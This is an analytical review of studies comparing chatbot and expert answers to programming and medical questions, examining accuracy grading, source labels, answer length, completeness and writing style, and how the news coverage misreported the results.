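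Even if 17 of 22 is the right count, the excess of wrong answers could be due to chance. With five wrong ChatGPT answers for every three right ones, programmers who chose at random and picked ChatGPT 22 times would pick 17 or more wrong answers about one time in nine. At most, we can conclude that programmers were not clearly less likely to pick ChatGPT's answer when it was wrong.

By the same rough calculation, the programmers preferred the human answer almost four times out of five even when ChatGPT was right. If that is even roughly correct, the human answers had advantages besides accuracy. Their conciseness probably helped, and some of their plain style may have helped too, though the argument about good writing treats it as a handicap.

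### What the programmers said about their choices

After the rating session, the researchers interviewed each programmer for about ten minutes about the reasons for their choices. Ten of the 12 named correctness as the main factor. Eight mentioned qualities such as conciseness and comprehensiveness, and six looked for insight and information. Five mentioned the format and appearance of the answers.

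Language style mattered to six of the participants. Four liked ChatGPT's polite, well-structured language, and one participant explained, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something." The other two preferred the casual, spontaneous style of the human answers.

The researchers also asked why the programmers had missed errors. Seven said that ChatGPT's logical explanations and its comprehensive, easy-to-read solutions had made them believe an answer was correct. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant relation between how well a programmer knew a topic and whether they missed an error. With so few judgments, the study could have detected only a strong relation.

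The programmers' ways of checking help to explain the miss rate. Ten read the answer looking for logical flaws, seven searched for unfamiliar terms and consulted documentation, and four compared the two answers to see which made more sense. Kabir and colleagues do not list running the code among the methods, although the rules allowed it. Reading for logical flaws is reasonable, but it is the method most likely to fail when an explanation is fluent.

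Kabir and colleagues observed that the programmers caught obvious errors. The programmers often missed an error, or underestimated how serious it was, when they could confirm it only by running the code or consulting documentation. Two participants accepted and preferred an answer with an obvious error.

The interviews are the most direct evidence for the view that good writing hides errors, because they come from people who had just been misled. But they depend on how well those people could explain their own mistakes. The researchers did not show the same wrong answer in polished and plain versions, which would have isolated the effect of style. The programmers also rated ChatGPT's answers, on average, as no more comprehensive than the human ones, which complicates the account. Comprehensiveness therefore cannot have been a general advantage, although it may have decided particular cases.

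Ten of the 12 interviewees stressed that people should verify ChatGPT's answers before using them. Participants suggested adding links to official documentation and a way to run the code next to the answer. Both would make it easier to check an answer without relying on its prose. Kabir and colleagues wanted more than ChatGPT's one-line warning about inaccurate information. They proposed showing how uncertain each answer is, but acknowledged research in which displaying a model's confidence was not enough to help programmers understand the risks.

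### How the result became a preference for ChatGPT

Programmers in the user study preferred the human answers almost two times out of three, and they rated ChatGPT's answers well below the human ones for correctness. News coverage often misreported this as a majority preference for ChatGPT. Nag (2024), in *Flaws in ChatGPT Found*, wrote that users "still preferred to use and blindly trust" ChatGPT's responses despite the errors.

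The 12 programmers preferred ChatGPT's answers in 34% of their choices, but Tech Monitor's *ChatGPT wrong over half the time on software questions* reported that 34% of users preferred them. That would be about four of the programmers, but the same programmer could prefer ChatGPT's answer on one question and the human answer on the next.

The wording of the paper's abstract made the mistake easy to make. After giving the error rate, it says that participants "still preferred ChatGPT answers 35% of the time" because of their comprehensiveness and articulate style. That is a minority of choices, and most of the programmers said they had chosen mainly by correctness. But if the percentage is left out, the sentence seems to describe a general preference for ChatGPT despite its errors.

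### Java developers who did prefer ChatGPT

Another study of Stack Overflow questions found the preference for ChatGPT's answers that news reports wrongly attributed to the Purdue study. *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (Kabir, Hassan and colleagues, 2023) came from a separate team, led from Virginia Tech by a different Kabir. Thirty Java developers each compared ten pairs of answers without knowing the sources, and they preferred ChatGPT's answer in 203 of 300 ratings (68%).

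The two studies used the same generation of ChatGPT and similar procedures. In both, raters could look things up and judged correctness before stating a preference. They spent roughly four minutes or less on each pair. The difference in results probably comes more from the questions.

The Virginia Tech team of Kabir, Hassan and colleagues used 130 Stack Overflow discussions that programmers had cited in the code of real projects. Cited discussions tend to be well known, and these were old enough for earlier research to have collected them. The Purdue researchers found ChatGPT most accurate on popular and older questions. Most of the 130 also asked for code to do a common task, such as joining two lists of values. The Virginia Tech team condensed each one into a short, clear prompt, while the Purdue team gave ChatGPT the questions as people had posted them and noticed that it often focused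 on the wrong part of a long one.

The developers in the Java study may have preferred ChatGPT's answers because those answers were more accurate. We can't tell, because the study didn't check accuracy separately. The researchers compared all 130 pairs themselves and judged ChatGPT's answer better in 97 of them, but their criteria were relevance, readability, comprehensiveness, informativeness and how easily a developer could reuse the code. A wrong answer could do well on most of these.

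They did test ChatGPT's code in a related task, giving it 48 Java files from real projects, each with a change request based on one of the Stack Overflow questions. They compared its revisions with those the developers had made, and only 22 of the 48 were correct. Fitting a change into an existing program is harder than answering a general question, so the failures don't mean that the answers the developers preferred were wrong. But they are a reason not to infer from a 68% preference that the code would have worked.

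## Lay raters and medical answers graded for accuracy

The raters in the Reddit and Stack Overflow studies knew medicine or programming. Most people who ask a chatbot about their health have no medical training, and Shekar and colleagues focused on them. Their study, released as a preprint and then published in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025, consists mainly of three experiments with about 100 lay raters each.

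### What "low accuracy" meant

The 150 HealthTap questions came in equal numbers from six areas of medicine, including symptoms, medications and surgery. The researchers put each question to a version of GPT-3 called text-davinci-002, with its default settings. Four general physicians from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, then graded the model's answers. They graded accuracy and completeness separately, so they could mark an answer correct even if it left something out.

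Each physician judged whether all the information in an answer was accurate, choosing yes (3 points), maybe (2) or no (1), so an answer's total could range from 4 to 12. The researchers classed the 84 answers (56%) that scored 10 or more as high accuracy and the other 66 (44%) as low accuracy.

An answer with three "maybe" grades and one "yes" scores 9, so it counted as low accuracy even though no physician had called it inaccurate. On the grading form, "maybe" meant that the information was "up for debate or is very dependent on the situation", which is true of much sound medical advice.

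The lay raters did not see all 66 of these answers. The researchers chose 30 from each accuracy group, plus 30 doctors' answers.

The researchers did not sort the doctors' answers by accuracy, so good and bad ones went into the same group. Three of the four physicians later graded all 150 of these answers, giving them an average of 2.7 points per physician. The model's low-accuracy answers had, by definition, at most 2.25. The headline version of the study assumes that the doctors' answers were more accurate than the model's low-accuracy ones, and on average these physicians graded them that way. But the grades varied widely, so some of the doctors' answers must have scored badly too.

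### How physicians graded when they did not know the source

The four physicians knew that they were grading a model. To find out whether this affected the grades, the researchers asked six other physicians, in two groups of three, to grade both kinds of answer blind. Each group saw one answer to each of the 150 questions, and whenever one group saw the doctor's answer, the other saw the model's. The highest possible total from three physicians was 9.

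| Average grade out of 9 | Doctors' answers | GPT-3's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, source hidden | 8.24 | 8.11 |
| Accuracy, source known | 8.12 | 7.00 |
| Completeness, source hidden | 7.43 | 7.23 |
| Completeness, source known | 7.29 | 6.29 |

The blinded physicians graded the two kinds of answer almost alike for accuracy and completeness, and neither difference was statistically significant. The physicians who knew the source marked the model down by about a point on both measures. Different people did the two rounds of grading, but the informed physicians weren't simply harsher, because they gave the doctors' answers almost the same grades as the blinded physicians did.

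This makes the 44% figure seem less reliable. With three graders, the researchers set the cutoff for low accuracy at 6 points. Given the average and spread of the blind grades, at most about one in six of GPT-3's answers can have scored that low. This cutoff is a little more lenient than the one for four graders, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, physicians grading blind would probably have put far fewer answers in the low-accuracy group. Some of the lay raters who trusted a "low-accuracy" answer may have been agreeing with a physician who didn't know its source.

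Shekar and colleagues describe the difference as a bias against AI, but it could also reflect greater care. A physician who knows that a model wrote an answer may look up a claim they would accept from a colleague, and find it wrong. Deciding between these explanations would require checking the disputed answers against medical references, but the study used the physicians' grades as its standard of accuracy.

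### Guessing who wrote an answer

In the first experiment, 98 people each read ten answers and guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each one. They correctly identified the source of 50% of the doctors' answers, 53% of the high-accuracy model answers and 50% of the low-accuracy ones. Their confidence averaged close to 4 out of 5 and was about as high when they were wrong as when they were right.

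The Stack Overflow programmers had usually recognized ChatGPT's answers. The HealthTap raters had fewer clues to an answer's source, because GPT-3's answers were about as long as the doctors' and raters saw only one answer per question.

Expertise in a subject doesn't always help people recognize a language model's writing about it. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 readers with a background in machine learning to judge abstracts of machine learning papers. The papers' researchers had written some of the abstracts, a language model had written others, and the model had edited the rest. The readers could not reliably tell these apart, although they too were confident. They still tended to rate an abstract higher when they believed a person had written it.

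Raters in the HealthTap study couldn't recognize the model's answers, so the blinding in the next experiment probably kept raters' opinions of AI from affecting the scores.

### The ratings

In the second experiment, 96 other people each rated ten answers without being told the source. Each kind of answer received about 300 ratings. The figures below are averages on a scale from 1 to 5, except validity, which is the share of ratings in which people judged the answer valid.

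| | Doctors | High-accuracy GPT-3 | Low-accuracy GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I understand the response | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Valid | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would search for more information | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

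The high-accuracy answers scored significantly higher than the doctors' answers for validity, trustworthiness and completeness. The low-accuracy answers also scored higher than the doctors', but the differences were smaller and not significant.

Both kinds of model answer were significantly easier to understand than the doctors' answers. In one of the printed exchanges, someone asked whether medical marijuana would interact badly with two blood pressure drugs and with a pacemaker that "performs 87%" of an elderly person's heartbeats. The doctor objected to the question, explained that pacemakers send small electrical shocks and do not perform heartbeats, and ended with a clipped remark that no trial data exist and that there is "zero basis to believe healthy". GPT-3 wrote that research is limited and advised asking a health care provider before using marijuana. The person learns from either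 answer that nobody has good evidence. The doctor's answer also corrects a misunderstanding about pacemakers, but it is hard for a lay reader to follow.

A rater who finds an answer hard to follow may reasonably give it a low mark for completeness, and perhaps for trust. The doctors therefore lost some marks because their writing was worse, regardless of how accurate their answers were, but the study did not measure how many.

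The three questions about what raters would do next produced no significant differences. Yet the MIT Media Lab summary reports a high tendency to follow "potentially harmful medical advice" and to "incorrectly seek unnecessary medical attention". The raters did say they would probably follow the low-accuracy advice, with an average of 3.85. But the physicians graded the answers for accuracy, completeness and how definite they were, not for possible harm. No one established which of the people asking needed to see a doctor, and seeing one may be the right decision for someone with a worrying symptom and a doubtful answer from the internet.

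Another problem is that all three questions began with an instruction to imagine asking one's own doctor. The raters' responses may therefore partly reflect how willing people are to follow a doctor.

The raters were also not patients and had no stake in the advice. Of the 96 raters, 83 were under 50. Shekar and colleagues acknowledge that people with the condition being asked about might know more about it and care more about the answer.

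### Why the tie does not prove equality

Researchers usually call a difference significant if its p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, is below 0.05. In the comparison of the low-accuracy answers with the doctors' answers, the p-values were 0.28 for validity, 0.16 for trustworthiness and 0.18 for completeness. None of these differences was significant, but these results do not show that lay raters found the two kinds of answer equally good.

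The study's other comparisons show the flaw in that conclusion. The low-accuracy answers did not differ significantly from the high-accuracy answers either, with p-values of 0.12, 0.16 and 0.18. If "not significantly different" meant "equal", the low-accuracy answers would be equal to both the doctors' answers and the high-accuracy answers, so those two would have to be equal to each other. But they differed significantly. The low-accuracy answers fell between the other two, and the experiment was too small to distinguish them from either.

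There were hundreds of ratings but only 30 answers of each kind, so a few unusually good or bad answers could shift the average for their kind. Collecting more ratings of the same answers would not fix that.

A range of plausible values for the gap in trustworthiness is more informative than "not significant". A rough 95% range, calculated from the published averages and p-values, runs from about 0.05 points in favor of the doctors' answers to almost half a point in favor of the low-accuracy answers. To show that raters trusted both equally, the researchers would have had to decide beforehand on the largest gap that would not matter, then show that the whole range fell within it. If they had chosen a quarter of a point, the result would have failed this test.

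If lay raters were good at recognizing the doctors' expertise, they should have trusted the doctors' answers clearly more than answers that physicians considered doubtful. The range is hard to reconcile with a lead of any size for the doctors, which suggests that lay raters were not good at recognizing that expertise. This is the strongest conclusion the experiment supports about the low-accuracy answers.

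It is less clear whether the raters noticed inaccuracy at all. On average, they rated the low-accuracy answers below the high-accuracy ones on validity, trustworthiness and completeness, as one would expect if they sensed that something was wrong. But the differences were small and could be due to chance.

### Different questions for different answers

The high-accuracy and low-accuracy answers responded to different questions, because GPT-3 gave only one answer to each question and the physicians then sorted those answers into the two groups. The paper describes the doctors' answers as a further set of 30 distinct question-and-answer pairs, which suggests that the doctors answered different questions from GPT-3, although some may have overlapped.

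A model is more likely to be accurate when a question is easy, and an easy question may also allow a clearer and more reassuring answer. Raters may therefore have scored the high-accuracy answers higher partly because the questions were easier. The comparison with the doctors has a similar weakness if the doctors' 30 questions happened to be harder, or more awkwardly worded, than the model's.

The raters reported understanding the three sets of questions about equally well, with averages of 3.98, 4.07 and 3.87. This is somewhat reassuring, but a question can be easy to understand and still hard to answer, like the one about marijuana and the pacemaker. The statistical analysis accounted for some question-and-answer pairs getting higher ratings than others, but it could not separate the effect of a question from that of its answer if the two always appeared together.

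The test with blinded physicians was better designed. The doctor and the model answered the same questions, and different people read the two answers. Using this design with lay raters would have made the comparison between doctors and the model much cleaner.

### Telling raters who wrote the answer

The third experiment tested the effect of source labels. At the start, the researchers told each of 100 new participants that all the answers came from a doctor, from an AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI. They assigned each participant's label at random, and everyone then read a mixture of doctors' and model answers as before.

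The labels had no significant effect on ratings of validity or completeness, or on what raters said they would do. They did affect trustworthiness:

| Label shown to raters | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy GPT-3 | Low-accuracy GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 4.15 | 4.55 | 4.09 |
| AI | 3.87 | 4.10 | 3.93 |
| Doctor assisted by AI | 3.75 | 4.10 | 4.01 |

Raters trusted the high-accuracy answers significantly more under the "doctor" label than under either of the other labels. They also trusted the doctors' own answers significantly more under "doctor" than under "doctor assisted by AI". The label made no significant difference to their trust in the low-accuracy answers.

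Shekar and colleagues' results don't establish the combined effect they infer, in which a doctor's name raises trust only when the answer is also accurate. The averages for the low-accuracy answers moved in the same direction, just by less, and each label group had only about 33 people. A label could have the same modest effect on all three kinds of answer, yet that effect could be statistically significant for only some. To show that accuracy changes the label's effect, the researchers would have needed to test the difference between the effects directly.

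Larger experiments confirm that the author label matters. Reis, Reis and Kunde (*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, *Nature Medicine*, 2024) showed people four short exchanges about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. ChatGPT drafted the answers, and a physician edited them and checked their accuracy. Everyone read the same text, but the stated author was either a human physician, an AI, or both together.

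In the first of their two studies, with 1,050 participants, people rated the advice as more reliable and more empathetic when they believed that a physician alone had written it. The effects were small. Reliability ratings differed by 0.28 standard deviations between the physician and AI labels, which means that a randomly chosen person who saw the physician label would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who saw the AI label about 58% of the time. The label had no effect on how easy people found the advice to understand.

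The second study, with 1,230 people representative of the UK population, gave the same results. It also found that people were less willing to follow the advice if they thought AI had been involved. But they didn't seem less interested in getting it. When the researchers offered a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers, about as many people saved it in the AI group (18.5%) as in the physician group (19.3%).

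*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) compared the effect of the source with that of the message in a survey experiment with 1,502 American adults in July 2025. Each participant read advice that supposedly came from a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. Again, people found the same advice more credible when they thought it came from the human nurse.

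Landrum and colleagues also varied whether the advice matched common sense. For example, some participants read that a patient with chest discomfort should seek emergency care at once, while others read that a heart attack was unlikely in the circumstances and the patient should treat acid reflux. The researchers considered both versions accurate, but participants found the commonsense advice more credible, especially where the risk was high. This difference was about as large as the one between nurse and AI, and sometimes larger.

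This may help explain why doubtful answers did so well on HealthTap. Someone without medical training can judge whether an answer sounds plausible, and a fluent model's answers usually do. GPT-3 wrote that lung reduction surgery might help with air trapped under the skin, which is roughly what a lay reader would guess, so the doctor's flat "no" was the more surprising answer.

### Adding a doctor to the label

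Like many researchers, Shekar and colleagues recommend that doctors supervise AI advice. They acknowledge, though, that their raters trusted answers labeled "Doctor assisted by AI" no more than those labeled "AI". Reis and colleagues found the same with their combined label.

Doctors may lose some trust by using AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated physicians described in one of four ways. Physicians averaged 3.88 for trustworthiness when the description did not mention AI, 3.66 when it said they used AI for administrative work, and about 3.6 when it said they used AI for diagnosis or treatment. Participants were also less willing to make an appointment with a physician who used AI.

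These are reactions to a phrase or a short description, and they don't show whether supervised answers are more accurate. A doctor's check could remove a dangerous error and still leave readers less trusting than if nobody had mentioned AI. The wording may matter, since Reis and colleagues cite earlier research in which people trusted the combination of humans and AI more once assured that humans would make the decisions.

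### Trust in the answer and trust in AI

The paper *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* cites "a recent MIT study", apparently the HealthTap one, for the claim that patients often trust AI recommendations more than those of human clinicians, even when the AI's advice is "demonstrably incorrect". But the raters were not patients, and an answer could count as low accuracy even if no physician had called it inaccurate. In the experiment that produced the result, the researchers had not told the raters that any of the answers came from an AI, and people in the first experiment had been unable to tell, so the ratings reflected trust in the text rather than in its source. When the researchers named the source, the AI label lowered trust compared with the doctor label.

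In ordinary life, people usually know whether they are talking to a chatbot or a doctor. The ratings given under a true label in the third experiment are the closest match to this situation. Doctors' answers labeled "doctor" averaged 4.15 for trustworthiness, compared with 4.10 for high-accuracy model answers labeled "AI" and 3.93 for low-accuracy ones labeled "AI", so the model's lead disappears. The researchers did not test these differences, and the groups were small, so the order could easily change in a repeat.

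*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) reports similar results from a later experiment, in which human and model texts carried true or false labels of who wrote them. Overall, participants trusted the model's texts slightly more than the human ones (3.97 against 3.89), but they trusted texts labelled as human more than those labelled as AI (4.04 against 3.82). When the labels were true, they trusted the human texts more (4.01 against 3.87).

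Correctly labeling who wrote each answer doesn't always reverse raters' preference. In the large online repeat of the Reddit comparison, raters still scored ChatGPT's answers higher for quality than the physicians' when both were correctly labeled, because the gap without labels had been much larger.

Distrust of answers labeled as AI may also fade as people see what AI can do. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* reports that people at first preferred the AI's advice for only 27% of moral dilemmas. The share rose to 47% once they had evidence of its quality, and it was 53.7% when the advice had no label. The study was about ethics, but patients might well become less distrustful too after several good answers from a chatbot.

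An AI label would protect people best if it lowered their trust in bad answers more than in good ones. In the HealthTap experiment, changing the label from "doctor" to "AI" lowered trust by 0.45 points for high-accuracy answers and 0.16 points for low-accuracy answers. The difference may be due to chance, but there is no evidence here that the label made raters more discerning.

Most label experiments can't address this because they used only good advice. Reis and colleagues used answers that a physician had checked. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, a German experiment, a nutritional scientist screened every text because the researchers thought it unethical to knowingly spread misinformation. They note that labels might affect trust more when the information is poor.

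## How much of the preference comes from length, completeness and style

Chatbot answers are usually longer than expert answers, cover more, and read more smoothly. Because these qualities tend to come together, a rater who cares about length will often pick the same answer as one who cares about completeness. Some comparisons can still help separate these effects, because the chatbot's answers were the same length as the experts' or shorter, or because raters found them no more complete.

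### Longer physician replies on Reddit

On Reddit, ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' replies 52. A quarter of the physicians' replies had 17 words or fewer. Ayers and colleagues expected patients in a clinic to write longer questions than people on a forum, so they checked whether their result held when they kept only the longer physician replies. ChatGPT still won, but by less:

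| Physician replies included | ChatGPT preferred | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 78.6% | 3.7 to 1 | 1.30 |
| Longer than the median | 71.4% | 2.5 to 1 | 0.92 |
| Longest quarter | 62.0% | 1.6 to 1 | 0.49 |

The odds are the share of verdicts for ChatGPT divided by the share for the physicians, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. Log-odds are 0 when raters split evenly, and each equal increase multiplies the odds by the same factor. This makes them better than percentages for comparing leads of different sizes, because near 100% even a large change in the odds barely changes the percentage.

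ChatGPT's lead shrank by 62%, from 1.30 to 0.49. This doesn't establish how much of the preference comes from length alone, because longer replies also contain more. A physician who writes 100 words has room for a reason, a warning sign and some reassurance, and the raters may have liked those rather than the length itself. The physicians who wrote longer replies may also have been more careful or chosen questions they knew well.

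There is also an error in the other direction, because even the longest physician replies were probably shorter than ChatGPT's answers. If all the physicians' replies averaged 52 words, the averages of the four quarters, grouped by length, add up to 208. The second and third quarters each averaged at least 17 words, which leaves at most 174 for the longest quarter. So in most cases the raters were still comparing a physician's reply with a longer answer, and ChatGPT's lead might have been smaller at equal length.

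The size of the fall is also uncertain. The longest quarter contains only about 49 exchanges, and the researchers' margin of error for the 62.0% runs from 54.0% to 69.3%. That is 0.16 to 0.81 in log-odds, so between an eighth and nearly two-thirds of the original lead could have remained.

The groups in the table overlap, since the longest quarter is part of the longer half. If we separate them, ChatGPT must have won about 86% of verdicts against the shorter half of the physicians' replies, 81% against the next quarter, and 62% against the longest. Most of the drop came in the longest quarter, where physicians wrote more than 62 words. That may be roughly the length at which a reply can explain something and not only state it.

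### Length in other medical comparisons

Lay raters showed a similar pattern. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (Kim et al., 2024) compared clinicians' replies with AI answers to 59 messages from patients' health records. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports that the satisfaction ratings came from 30 laypeople. Satisfaction averaged 3.96 for the AI answers and 3.05 for the clinicians' replies, which were less than a fifth as long (254 characters against 1,471).

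Raters were more satisfied with longer replies from clinicians. A reply one standard deviation longer than average scored 0.23 standard deviations higher on satisfaction. For the AI answers, the increase was 0.10 and not significant. Extra sentences may help a very short reply more than one that already fills several paragraphs. But with only about 200 ratings on each side, the difference between 0.23 and 0.10 could be due to chance.

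Patients don't seem to want unlimited detail. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, which used questions about weight-loss surgery, patients rated the length of each answer from 1 (far too short) to 5 (far too long), with 3 as the ideal. They found the physicians' answers a little short, at 2.4 on average, and the model's a little long, at 3.4. The model's answers were only slightly closer to the ideal length, but patients also rated them more complete, at 4.5 against 3.4.

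On HealthTap, the doctors' answers averaged 47 words, GPT-3's high-accuracy answers 44 and its low-accuracy answers 40, and Shekar and colleagues found no significant difference in length. Lay raters still rated the high-accuracy answers significantly higher than the doctors', so length can't explain the model's advantage here. Length may still have mattered on Reddit, where the gap was far larger.

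### Senior diabetes clinicians and GPT-5.1

The most detailed analysis of length is in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which tested a much newer model. The researchers recruited six senior diabetes clinicians from British hospitals, each with at least ten years of experience. They built 12 cases, each combining an invented patient history with real readings from a continuous glucose monitor, a wearable sensor that tracks sugar levels through the day.

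Each clinician answered 12 patient questions about each of two cases, writing in plain English as they would to a patient. A chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered the same 144 questions. It received the glucose data, the patient history and short extracts from a library of guidelines and patient education materials. The six clinicians then rated the answers blind, with three ratings for each answer and nobody rating their own. These are the averages on a scale from 1 to 5:

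| | Chatbot | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy | 4.40 | 3.84 |
| Adherence to guidelines | 4.31 | 3.82 |
| Clear and feasible next steps | 4.42 | 3.43 |
| Use of the patient's details | 4.25 | 3.38 |
| Clarity | 4.44 | 3.73 |
| Empathy | 4.37 | 3.30 |
| Overall (average of the six) | 4.37 | 3.58 |

The chatbot's answers averaged 211 words, the same as ChatGPT's on Reddit. The clinicians' answers averaged 73, although the researchers had suggested 150 to 250. Within each group, an answer's word count did not significantly predict its overall rating, so Guo and colleagues concluded that they had no evidence that length explained the chatbot's lead.

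That conclusion is fair, but it does not mean that length had no effect. The clinicians often disagreed about the same answer. The reliability of a single overall rating was 0.27, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, and that much noise can hide a modest effect. Few chatbot answers were as short as a typical clinician's, so it is also hard to estimate how the ratings would have compared if both had written the same amount.

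The six clinicians' average answer length ranged from 40 to 191 words, and the chatbot tended to score higher than each of them. This was true even for the clinician who averaged 191 words, nearly as many as the chatbot. That comparison rests on only one clinician and 24 answers, but it is hard to explain by length alone.

In the diabetes study, longer clinician answers received lower empathy ratings, by about a quarter of a point for every additional 100 words. On Reddit, longer physician replies had scored higher for empathy. The wordiest clinician in the diabetes study wrote more than 40% of all the clinicians' words, so that study's result may mainly reflect that person's manner.

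### Asking the chatbot to be brief

Another approach is to give the chatbot a word limit. The cancer study did this and found a smaller lead for the chatbot than the Reddit study had, but the two studies differed in ways other than length.

In *Comparing Provider and ChatGPT Responses to Breast Reconstruction Patient Questions* (Soroudi, Gozali and colleagues, 2024), two versions of ChatGPT each gave a full and a brief answer to ten questions from patients' electronic messages. Plastic surgeons and advanced practice providers (clinicians such as nurse practitioners) also answered the questions. Two plastic surgeons graded accuracy from 1 to 5, and medical students graded empathy.

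On average, the surgeons rated the brief chatbot answers 4.6 for accuracy, all the chatbot answers together 4.5, and the human answers 4.3. Neither chatbot figure differs significantly from the human one. Brevity therefore doesn't seem to have lowered the chatbot's accuracy ratings, though with ten questions the study could detect only a large effect.

It is unclear whether brevity made the chatbot seem less empathetic, because the published figures conflict. All the chatbot answers together averaged 2.9 for empathy, significantly above the human answers' 2.0. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2026), a review of empathy studies, lists the brief chatbot answers as not significantly different from the human ones (p = 0.125). But an earlier conference abstract by the surgical team that ran the study, *Comparing Provider and Artificial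 Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Breast Reconstruction Patient Questions* (Soroudi and colleagues), reports that the brief answers scored significantly higher than the human ones, at 2.875 against 2.013. The abstract gives exactly the same average and spread for the brief answers as for all the chatbot answers together, so one of the figures may be a copying error.

Howcroft and colleagues also state that two studies found lower empathy ratings when researchers restricted the length of a chatbot's answers, and they cite the Reddit study as one of them. In that study, Ayers and colleagues selected longer physician replies but did not restrict the length of ChatGPT's. The claim therefore depends on the breast reconstruction study, where the figures disagree.

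### When completeness helps and when it misleads

A complete answer is usually more useful than a partial one, but a rater can easily see that an answer covers causes, symptoms and next steps without knowing whether any of it is right.

In one exchange that Ayers and colleagues published, a person had found a hard lump on the penis, was worried about cancer, and asked whether to go to an emergency department, go to a walk-in center or make an appointment. The physician replied that the area has no glands and that the lump was not an emergency, and advised taking the first available appointment. ChatGPT listed possible causes, wrote that nobody could identify the lump without an examination, and described changes that would justify going sooner. Unlike the physician, it also addressed the person's main fear, writing that most such lumps are not cancer.

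All three raters preferred ChatGPT's answer and gave it the highest possible grade for quality, 5, while the physician's answer averaged 3.33. ChatGPT listed an enlarged lymph node among the possible causes. This made its answer look more thorough, but the suggestion was wrong if the physician was right that there are no glands there.

In another exchange, someone described painful swelling around the buttocks, a little blood and a bad smell. The physician suggested an infected pilonidal cyst, a pocket in the skin near the tailbone, and recommended primary or urgent care. ChatGPT listed hemorrhoids, a tear in the skin, infection, abscesses, cancer and inflammatory bowel disease. Infection and abscesses are close to the physician's suggestion, but ChatGPT didn't mention a pilonidal cyst. Two of the three raters preferred ChatGPT's answer, and its average quality rating was 4.00, compared with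 3.00 for the physician's.

The doctor could have been wrong, since nobody had examined the patient. Still, an experienced doctor's best guess can be more informative to a patient than a list of six possibilities, because the doctor has already discarded the unlikely ones. Someone who judges completeness by the number of items will give the doctor no credit for ruling those out.

An expert may also leave an answer incomplete on purpose. Burns and colleagues found that physicians' first replies were often a series of questions, apparently to gather the information they needed for a diagnosis. The chatbots sometimes asked questions too, but they rarely did so without also giving an answer, often a list of explanations from most to least likely. Burns and colleagues did not check whether the additional detail was correct. If the right advice depends on a missing fact, asking for that fact is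 the better reply, even though it doesn't yet answer the patient's question.

Lay raters and physicians can also disagree about which answers are complete. On HealthTap, lay raters found GPT-3's high-accuracy answers more complete than the doctors', but physicians who graded blind saw no significant difference between the two. Lay raters were asked whether an answer was "complete and satisfactory", so a smoothly written answer could have scored higher without covering more.

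Completeness is a good reason to prefer an answer when the additions are correct and the asker needs them, as with the instructions for rinsing bleach from an eye. It misleads when a rater treats coverage as evidence of accuracy. The ratings look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a separate accuracy check. The Stack Overflow study included one, and at least 17% of ChatGPT's answers were both comprehensive and wrong.

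### What people say about style, and what the texts show

Both raters' comments and measurements of the text provide evidence that style affects preference. The Stack Overflow programmers praised ChatGPT's polite, well-organized explanations, and the researchers found through word counts that ChatGPT wrote more confidently than the human experts.

These findings support each other, but they don't prove that style changed anyone's choice. People often don't know what persuaded them, and someone who trusts an answer because it sounds confident will probably say that the explanation made sense. The word counts show that the two sets of answers differed in tone, but the counts would have been the same if the programmers had chosen entirely by content and ChatGPT had happened to write both its good and its bad answers politely.

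Readability formulas are even less help in explaining the preference. Shekar and colleagues scored the HealthTap answers with Flesch Reading Ease, which is related to the formula in the cancer study and gives higher scores to easier texts. The doctors' answers averaged 24.6, the high-accuracy model answers 20.8 and the low-accuracy ones 30.4. They also used a program to score how positive or negative each answer was. Neither measure differed significantly between the three groups, and they concluded that they had controlled for differences in language.

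But the lay raters found both kinds of model answer significantly easier to understand than the doctors' answers. The same was true in the first experiment, where people only guessed the source. The raters were responding to something the formula doesn't measure, perhaps the doctors' typing errors, missing words and abrupt phrasing. The HealthTap study therefore makes length an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out style.

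The formula is a poor guide to what raters like in other comparisons too. The human answers about breast reconstruction were much easier to read by this measure (53.3 against 36.0 for the chatbots), but the medical students gave them lower marks for empathy. By contrast, *Quality, Empathy, and Readability of AI Chatbot Responses to the Survivorship Needs*, which compared chatbots' answers for young people with melanoma, found that easier answers tended to score higher on quality and empathy. Word count had little association with empathy. That study compared only a few chatbots, so one unusual chatbot could have produced either pattern.

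The most consistent difference in style is warmth. Howcroft and colleagues reviewed 15 studies comparing chatbots with health professionals, and in 13 of them raters found a chatbot significantly more empathetic. Both exceptions concerned dermatology. In the 13 studies whose results they could combine, the average lead was 0.87 standard deviations, which means a chatbot's answer would seem more empathetic than a professional's about 73% of the time. But only one of the 15 studies used a validated empathy scale, and their results varied widely.

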